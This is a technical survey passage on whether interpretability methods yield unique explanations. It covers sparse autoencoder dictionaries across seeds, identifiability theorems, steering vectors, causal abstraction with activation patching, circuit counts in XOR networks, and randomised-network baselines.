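*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of features as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). The paper illustrates atomicity with images that each have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

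The large dictionary has a lower SAE loss than the small one. Suppose "blue" and "square" are orthogonal unit vectors b and s, and a blue square has activation b + s. The small dictionary represents it using two elements with a total strength of 2. The large one uses the single direction (b + s)/√2 with strength √2, or about 1.41. Both fit perfectly, but the large dictionary's representation is sparser and has a lower penalty. The uniqueness theorem doesn't rule out the large dictionary, because here the strengths don't vary freely and many pairs, such as "blue" and "red", never occur together.

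To test whether SAE dictionaries are complete, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 elements. They inserted single features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some features lowered the error, so the smaller SAE had missed information. These features usually had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every element of the smaller SAE. Other features raised the error because they duplicated something the smaller SAE already represented.

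Leask and colleagues tested whether an SAE's features are atomic by training a second SAE on the first one's dictionary directions. The second SAE decomposed a feature for "Einstein" into features that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This shows that the first SAE's directions can be written as sparse combinations of other directions, but not that the language model assembles "Einstein" from those parts. The researchers say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

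### Dictionaries from different seeds

Even SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

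Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seeds. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's.

| Study | Activations | Dictionary size | Features with a match in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | 42% |
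| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, an MLP | About 131,000 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream at layer 7 | 16,384 | About 75% on average |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the models, layers and dictionary sizes differ, and only Paulo and Belrose required the encoder vectors to match. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in hundreds of dimensions, but vectors with that cosine are still about 46 degrees apart. In the earlier example, "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with "blue", so a 0.7 threshold on decoder vectors would count them as the same feature.

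The overlap between seeds also depends on training time. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), which uses a stricter threshold of 0.9, found that for SAEs with 16,384 features, the overlap rose during training and reached 19.8% after about 200 million activations. When two runs started from the same weights and differed only in data order, their overlap fell to 30.0%. The studies in the table kept the order fixed, so they probably miss some of the variation between independent runs.

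More training doesn't seem to remove the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. As they increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. The type of SAE had a larger effect, as the next table shows. (A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.)

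| SAE type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Among the TopK SAEs, stability falls as k rises. Paulo and Belrose found the same trend. We would expect it from the uniqueness condition, since independence among 2k elements is a stronger requirement when k is larger. But k can't be the whole explanation, because the JumpReLU SAE has more active features than the last TopK SAE and explains as much variance, yet has about a third as many unstable features.

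These experiments don't prove that more than one dictionary is optimal, because an SAE's loss has many local minima where training can stop. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to these minima. Whether the cause is local minima or multiple optimal dictionaries, a researcher interpreting one trained SAE might have gotten a different list of features from another run.

### What the unstable features have in common

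Unstable features contribute less to an SAE's reconstruction than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of each kind, taking four times as many unstable features because these are active less often. Removing the unstable features still had a much smaller effect on both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings in 38.9% of cases for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones.

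Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features come from subspaces that each SAE divides up differently. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, eight of them active at a time. Eighty features pointed in general directions, while the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so these features violate the uniqueness condition.

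Something similar may happen with real concepts. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 features whose combined reconstructions of weekday names form a cycle. A cycle in a plane has no preferred axes, and an SAE can cover it with three directions or seven, starting at any angle.

For GPT-2, the evidence is less clear. The directions that best summarise one run's unstable features also fit those of other runs well, but some of that fit is expected by chance. The unstable features have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and a subspace that large captures about 60% of the squared length of a random vector. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run did almost as well in another, which is stronger evidence of a shared subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that shared subspaces may not account for every unstable feature.

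A feature with a plausible description won't necessarily reappear in another run. Some of the features that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of two runs had descriptions that predicted their activity well, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the SAEs' features were stable, but many scored high on interpretability.

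Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that features are real. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) proposes reporting the average similarity between paired features in two dictionaries. This would make methods easier to compare, although an average of 0.8 could mean that every feature matches fairly well or that half match perfectly and half poorly. If the objective favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", every run may learn "blue square". The dictionaries would then be statistically identifiable without matching the features that generated the activations.

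### Methods that guarantee uniqueness

One response is to state assumptions under which only one list of concepts can fit. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats concepts as hidden random variables that generate the activations. Its main theorem is that the remaining ambiguity consists of the maps from one set of concepts to another that are compatible with both our assumptions about how the concepts are distributed and our assumptions about how they produce activations. For a linear mixture of independent standard Gaussians, these maps are the rotations and reflections.

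The framework requires different distributions of concepts to produce different distributions of activations. The three directions in the plane don't meet this requirement if codes can take any value, since (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same activation. If we permit only k-sparse codes, a dictionary meets the requirement whenever every 2k of its elements are linearly independent.

Randomness can also make the concepts ambiguous. In one of Squires and Ravikumar's examples, an activation is either u or v, with equal probability. Two models could explain this. In the first, two concepts are equally common, and one always produces u while the other always produces v. In the second, concept a occurs 75% of the time and produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while concept b occurs the other 25% of the time and always produces v. We can identify the concept from v in the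 first model, but in the second, a and b are equally likely given v. The theorem rules out such cases by requiring all the compared models to share the same source of randomness.

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues had already studied this problem for image models in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022). Besides ICA, they proposed choosing directions whose values depend on separate sets of pixels. This can recover correlated concepts, such as a dark background and a jack-o'-lantern. Their proof assumes that the encoder's output doesn't depend on any change in an image that the concepts can't explain, and that there are exactly as many concepts as dimensions.

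For language models, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use the order of the tokens. In the simplest version of their model, the activation at token t is xₜ = Gzₜ, and the concepts zₜ follow

zₜ = Bzₜ₋₁ + Mzₜ + εₜ.

The matrix B describes how concepts at one token influence those at the next, M describes influences within a token, and εₜ is independent noise. The theorem shows that the concepts can be recovered up to order and scale if, among other conditions, the influences are sparse and the past changes the distribution of the concepts in enough different ways. Recovering the concepts also determines B up to order and scale, so an interpreter could say which concepts influence which from one token to the next.

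To train the model, Song and colleagues require the map between activations and concepts to be linear and invertible. The model therefore can't have more concepts than activation dimensions, which rules out superposition, the main reason for using SAEs. They also assume that the noise follows a Laplace distribution, because Gaussian noise would permit rotations. But the theorem requires a smooth density, and the Laplace density has a sharp peak at zero.

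An approach from 2024 has a weaker goal than finding one direction for each concept. It defines a concept as an affine subspace, the set of representations z that satisfy some linear equations Az = b, and identifies these subspaces by comparing data from several environments. If we observe only Tz, where T is an invertible matrix, the equations become AT⁻¹(Tz) = b, so the concept is still an affine subspace. This definition suits concepts that need several dimensions, such as colour, but it doesn't identify axes within them.

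### Steering vectors

Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a vector v, usually multiplied by a strength α, to its activations. They often compute v as the average difference between activations on contrasting prompts. If the prompts are requests for formal and casual messages, for example, they often describe v as the direction for formality.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the model's outputs don't determine the steering vector v. They call two vectors equivalent if they produce the same outputs for every prompt and every strength. According to their theorem, every v has infinitely many equivalents that aren't multiples of it. The main proof relies on an approximation: adding v at strength α changes the output scores by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores.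 If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have approximately the same effect.

This argument assumes that a suitable v₀ exists, so it doesn't prove the full theorem. J typically has about 50,000 rows and 4,000 columns, so its shape doesn't guarantee a direction with zero effect. J also changes with the prompt, and the same v₀ would have to work for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect many directions to have little effect, but v₀ must have exactly zero effect.

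In models with LayerNorm, adding the same number to every coordinate of the residual stream leaves the output exactly the same, because every later component first subtracts the average. The two models that Venkatesh and Kurapath tested, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, use a normalisation that omits this subtraction.

Their second argument is the familiar change of basis, which turns v into Av for an invertible matrix A. This makes v in one version of a network equivalent to Av in another, but it doesn't make v and Av equivalent within the same network.

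The researchers computed vectors for formality, politeness and humour from 50 pairs of prompts each. They generated random vectors orthogonal to v and added them to v one at a time, keeping the length of the result close to the original. Adding an orthogonal vector always increases the length, so they must have either added a small one or rescaled the sum. For 100 new prompts, they scored the generated text from 0 to 1 using word lists and features of style. The difference between the scores with v and with the altered vector, divided by their standard deviation, averaged 0.080 for Qwen and 0.100 for Llama. A difference below 0.2 is usually considered negligible.

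But even on their own, the random vectors scored about 96% to 101% as high as v. A random direction has no particular connection with formality, so the scores may hardly respond to steering. The plotted formality scores support this, since they all lie between about 0.89 and 0.96, including those at strength zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath also predicted a high correlation between the scores for v and for the altered vector, but with ten random vectors per trait the correlations ranged from 0.016 to 0.414. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the vectors are equivalent or whether neither has much effect.

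A single trait score can't determine v. If the score is a linear function w·h, adding v or v + u to h raises it equally for any vector u orthogonal to w. In 2,048 dimensions, the possible u form a 2,047-dimensional space. The full set of output probabilities restricts v much more.

Venkatesh and Kurapath list assumptions that would make steering vectors unique, including sparsity, independent non-Gaussian traits, and data from several environments, but don't test them. The sparsity assumption is doubtful because the residual stream has no privileged basis.

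### Does it matter if several dictionaries fit?

Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the model actually uses. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend presenting SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition". If two dictionaries both help someone find errors in a model or predict its behaviour, we may not need to choose between them, just as we can describe the same rotation in two bases.

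The analogy with a change of basis fails when someone edits a feature. A change of basis comes with a rule for translating edits, so both descriptions predict the same result, but two SAE dictionaries have no such rule in general. With the six-element dictionary, removing "blue" from a blue square leaves the vector for "square". The nine-element dictionary has no separate feature for "blue", and removing "blue square" leaves nothing. Both dictionaries reconstruct the original activation equally well but lead to different edits, so good reconstruction isn't enough to justify either one.

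We can instead compare features by the effects of removing them. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing matched features from different runs has similar effects on the output of DINOv2, an image model. The share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper leaves open whether a feature that passes would also receive the same name in the other run.

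The existence of several dictionaries is a more serious problem for claims that a model lacks some feature. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. In their tests with nine SAEs, about 35% of a typical SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. So even if one SAE has no feature for deception, another might have one.

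## Can interventions single out one explanation?

Interventions can rule out explanations that input–output data can't distinguish, but they rarely leave only one. In networks small enough for researchers to check thousands of candidate explanations, many incompatible ones passed the usual tests. If we also allow any invertible change of coordinates, almost any algorithm that gives the right outputs can pass interventional tests.

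### Exchanging internal states

XOR is a function of two inputs, A and B, that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for it computes u = "A or B" and v = "not both A and B", then outputs "u and v". Another computes p = "A and not B" and q = "B and not A", then outputs "p or q". The two algorithms give the same output for all four combinations of A and B.

An intervention can distinguish the two algorithms. When we run the first algorithm on (1, 1), u is 1. If we then run it on (0, 0) with u held at 1, the output is 1 because v is also 1, although XOR is 0 for both inputs. If we do the same with p in the second algorithm, the output stays 0, because p is 0 on both inputs.

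Activation patching is an intervention on a neural network. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and records the activation of one part. They then run it on a base input, replace that part's activation with the recorded one, and look at the output. In a simpler variant, ablation, they replace the activation with zero or an average.

Causal abstraction uses such exchanges to test a whole algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines an algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. The algorithm is an abstraction of a network if we can match each variable to a part of the network's state so that intervening on either has the same effect on the output. This resembles the homomorphism condition for composition operators, but it also covers mixed states that no input produces. The usual score is interchange intervention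 accuracy (IIA), the share of base and source pairs for which the patched network and the patched algorithm give the same output.

An alignment map φ is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's vector h as φ(h). Each variable gets its own block of the new coordinates, so it need not correspond to particular neurons. To patch a variable, we compute φ(h) for the base and the source, replace the variable's block in the base with the one from the source, apply φ⁻¹ and run the rest of the network. Each variable corresponds to a group of neurons if φ is the identity, and to a linear subspace if φ is an orthogonal matrix. Distributed alignment search, a common method, learns such a matrix by gradient descent.

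Patching can test whether part of a state acts as a particular variable, but it can't show that one basis is the right one. If another version of the network stores Th instead of h, we can replace φ with φ ∘ T⁻¹, and every patch has the same effect as before.

### Counting the explanations of an XOR network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations meet mechanistic interpretability's criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR and ran three searches.

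1. They ran every circuit that connects the inputs to the output as a separate network, with everything else removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly.
2. For each perfect circuit, they went through the neurons layer by layer and listed the logic gates that fitted each neuron's activations. They found an average of 536 complete readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.
3. They took two candidate algorithms and tried to match their variables to groups of neurons. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, not counting those contained in a larger mapping, and both algorithms had some.

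Some of these explanations differ less than the counts suggest. In a second XOR network, the experimenters listed "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))" as separate algorithms. But their mappings assign the same distinctions to the same neurons, with only the labels 0 and 1 swapped.

Other readings differ only in states that never occur without intervention. In one circuit of the second network, the output neuron receives two values, s and t, and can be read as "not s" or as "t and not s". Across the four network inputs, (s, t) takes only the values (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the readings agree on all three. They disagree on (0, 0), which we could produce by patching s from the run on network input (0, 1) into the run on network input (1, 1). The 45,500 readings, unlike the 159 mappings, never had to pass a patching test, so their number overstates how much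 interventions leave undetermined.

The number of explanations grew sharply with network size. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. These figures exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

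Training conditions affected the number of explanations but did not make the explanation unique. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations each, but the decline stopped being significant after four gates. Training to a very low loss modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

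Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Combining any of these with all the earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network. Non-uniqueness can therefore occur in larger networks, but the layers they searched were tiny, and nobody has done a comparable count for a language model.

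### How a flexible map can fit any algorithm

The XOR study matched variables to groups of neurons. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
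- The network has room to give each variable its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- Without any patching, the network solves the task.

The theorem covers patches that use values recorded from real inputs, including runs that were themselves patched.

The XOR task shows how the proof works. Suppose a layer has two coordinates and the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are numbered 1 to 4.

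1. Choose φ so that the hidden state for input i becomes (i, i). Each coordinate alone then identifies the input, so it determines the value of every variable. Assign the first coordinate to the variable we want to test.
2. Patching that variable from input j into input i gives (j, i). If j and i differ, no input produces this pair, so we can choose φ⁻¹(j, i) freely.
3. Work out what the algorithm would output after the same patch. Let φ⁻¹(j, i) be an unused hidden state from which the network gives that output.

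For example, patching u from (0, 0) into (0, 1) gives the pair (1, 2). The algorithm "u and v" then outputs 0, so we choose a hidden state that leads to 0. Another algorithm has a copy of A as its only variable. Since A is 0 in both inputs, its output stays 1, so we choose a hidden state that leads to 1 instead. Both algorithms achieve perfect IIA on the same network.

Here φ is a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers, like those that satisfy the homomorphism condition when Φ is unrestricted. The first condition ensures that there are always unused hidden states, because a layer has uncountably many states and the inputs and patches use only countably many. This ambiguity is greater than that from commuting maps and imitation, where two rules had to be the same operator in different coordinates. In this theorem, the map also determines what happens in states the network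 never reaches on its own.

### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one. They compared neuron groups, orthogonal matrices and invertible neural networks as alignment maps.

One task was the name completion on which Dhor and Chen tested GPT-2. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABBA, as in the earlier sentence about Anna and Tom, or ABAB. Of four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. But a nonlinear map reached an IIA of 100% for untrained copies of all four.

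The theorem assumes that the model solves the task, so it doesn't cover the untrained models, which don't solve it. But the proof needs that assumption only for runs without patches. The IIA test uses patched runs, in which the map can supply the right answer.

For the largest model, an eight-layer nonlinear map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, so its score didn't show when the model learned the task. The linear map's score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did. This seems to favour the linear map, although Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that preference formally. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may itself learn part of the task.

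The second task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, the variables for the two comparisons fitted the first two layers of a small network much better than the third. With nonlinear maps, they fitted all three layers almost perfectly. The most complex maps also reached an IIA above 80% on an untrained network. But for an algorithm that stores a copy of the first vector, the IIA stayed near 50%, which is chance level, even with flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

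Testing on new data exposed some of the false matches. The learned map had a low IIA on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. The earlier test sentences were also new, but they used names from training. A held-out test can exclude a map that has memorised its training cases, provided the test differs from training in a way that matters to the proposed algorithm. Several maps might still pass a stricter test.

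### Why linearity is a substantive assumption

Restricting φ to linear maps blocks the lookup-table construction, but it assumes that the network stores information linearly. A layer could instead store a variable as the product of two coordinates, so that the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) mean "same", (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean "different", and later layers respond only to the sign of the product.

To patch this variable linearly, we exchange the components along a direction at some angle θ and leave the perpendicular components alone. Patching from (1, −1) into (1, 1) then gives

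(1 − sin 2θ, cos 2θ),

and patching from (−1, 1) into (1, 1) gives

(−cos 2θ, 1 − sin 2θ).

Both results should mean "different", so both products should be negative. The first is negative only if cos 2θ is negative, and the second only if it is positive, so no direction works. Exchanging both dimensions would work, but that replaces the whole state instead of isolating the variable. The nonlinear map (h₁, h₂) → (h₁h₂, h₂) succeeds in every case. A researcher who tried only linear maps might conclude that the layer doesn't contain the variable, even though the network depends on it.

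Interventions that use orthogonal maps also depend on how angles are measured, because they hold fixed whatever is perpendicular to the exchanged subspace. If a change of basis stretches the layer, different directions become perpendicular, and the best achievable IIA can change even though the network behaves the same. This matters where the weights can compensate for the stretch, as with an attention head's values, but not in the residual stream.

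A linear patch can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose h₁ records a variable that later layers ignore, while h₂ affects the output but is always 0. Replacing the component of (0, 0) along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of (1, 0) gives (½, ½). The output changes only because h₂ is no longer 0. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that patching a subspace can have this effect by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use. As with steering vectors, a change in the output doesn't establish that the network uses the chosen direction.

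### Testing against randomised networks

If a method finds convincing explanations in untrained networks, its results for trained networks need a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests.

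The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. We first specify the questions an explanation should answer, the explanations we will consider, and a measure of error. The best explanation has the lowest average error, and it is identifiable if no other explanation does equally well. IIA fits this scheme because it equals 1 minus the average error when the questions are patches.

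To test a finding, we apply the same method to B networks with the same architecture but random weights. If m of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + m)/(B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In the Pythia experiment, the nonlinear map scored 100% on untrained models, so m would equal B and p would be 1. Under this test, the map would therefore not count as evidence of what the model had learned.

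The paper applies the test to three linear probes, with 100 randomised networks for each. A probe for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, but it did not do significantly better than probes on randomised copies at any layer. A probe for parts of speech passed the test only at BERT's middle layers.

The third probe used Pythia-160M's representations of place names to predict the places' locations. The randomised copies kept the trained word embeddings, which already explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. Comparing the trained model with these copies separates what the trained layers contribute from what the embeddings already contain, which a comparison with chance can't do.

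*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that no such artefacts can remain if the baseline randomises all the weights. This is too strong, because a test at the 5% level still has up to a 5% chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one grows across many tests. The comparison also doesn't single out one explanation, since two incompatible circuits both pass if each does much better on the trained network than on random ones.

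### More interventions and simpler explanations

A small example in the same paper shows what additional interventions can achieve. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs Y = "A or B", so either node alone is enough to produce the right output. A candidate circuit keeps some of the nodes and sets the others to 0. The next table shows which circuits always match the network's output.

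| Nodes in the circuit | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | No |
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without interventions, three circuits fit. Two are tied for smallest, and a general preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose between them, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. Setting each node to 1 in turn rules out both of these smaller circuits.

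Adding interventions can never increase the number of explanations that predict every result exactly. But the circuit that remains here contains every internal node, so it doesn't simplify the network. To predict the effect of intervening on any node that can affect the output, a circuit has to keep all such nodes. We can get a smaller explanation only by leaving out some interventions or accepting some error, and either choice may again allow several explanations. In a large network, we also don't know in advance which interventions will reveal a redundant pathway.

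Simplicity is more useful for ruling out needlessly complicated explanations, such as an alignment map that memorises every patch. But we would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map, and Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to do this. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments either. They also question whether one extra node is enough reason to reject an otherwise different explanation.

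### Concepts that change behaviour one at a time

Another approach uses changes in behaviour to identify the coordinates. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, gives the example of a language model that reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants and other middle-income occupations its answer depends on the person's gender. This gives four classes of behaviour that depend on two concepts, occupation and gender.

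A concept is a causal differentiating concept for two classes if exchanging its value alone can move some example from the first class to the second, and exchanging the value of any other single concept never does. If the classes are middle-income men and middle-income women, that concept is gender. The method requires the classes of behaviour but no concept labels in advance.

Goyal and colleagues assume that the log-odds between classes are linear in the concepts z, which determines the learned concepts up to an affine map, ẑ = Az + c. They also assume that every concept differentiates some pair of classes, so those two classes contain examples that differ only in that concept.

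The second assumption can remove the remaining mixing. Suppose two examples differ by δ in concept r and agree in every other concept. Their learned representations differ by δ times column r of A. If this difference also has only one non-zero entry, so does column r. If this holds for every concept, A is a permutation with scaling.

The training loss, as written, doesn't fully enforce this, because it requires only that some pair of examples from the two classes differ in a single learned coordinate. If the concepts vary continuously, a rotated representation could meet this requirement with a different pair. The method still recovered the concepts well in tests on artificial data. Its average correlation with the true concepts was 0.89 to 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for two methods without the sparsity requirement. The artificial data satisfied the second assumption by design and had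 only two or three concepts.

When the assumptions hold, this approach can determine how the concepts are rotated, which patching under an unrestricted change of basis can't do. It doesn't label the resulting coordinates, and it finds only concepts that affect the chosen classes. If we grouped the salary model's answers so that middle-income men and women were in the same class, the classes wouldn't help the method separate gender.

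### When an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that explanations don't need to be unique if they help us predict or control a system. They compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, the 85 XOR circuits are equally good if we only want to predict the network's output on the four inputs.

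Someone who wants to know which algorithm a network implements also needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. As with feature dictionaries, uniqueness also matters in practice if the remaining explanations predict different results for an edit. In the network with two copies of X, the circuit containing only A reproduces every output, so an engineer might try to disable the behaviour by removing A. The output wouldn't change, because B would still produce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits equally well. Here, they would report that either pathway is sufficient, so the engineer would know to remove both.
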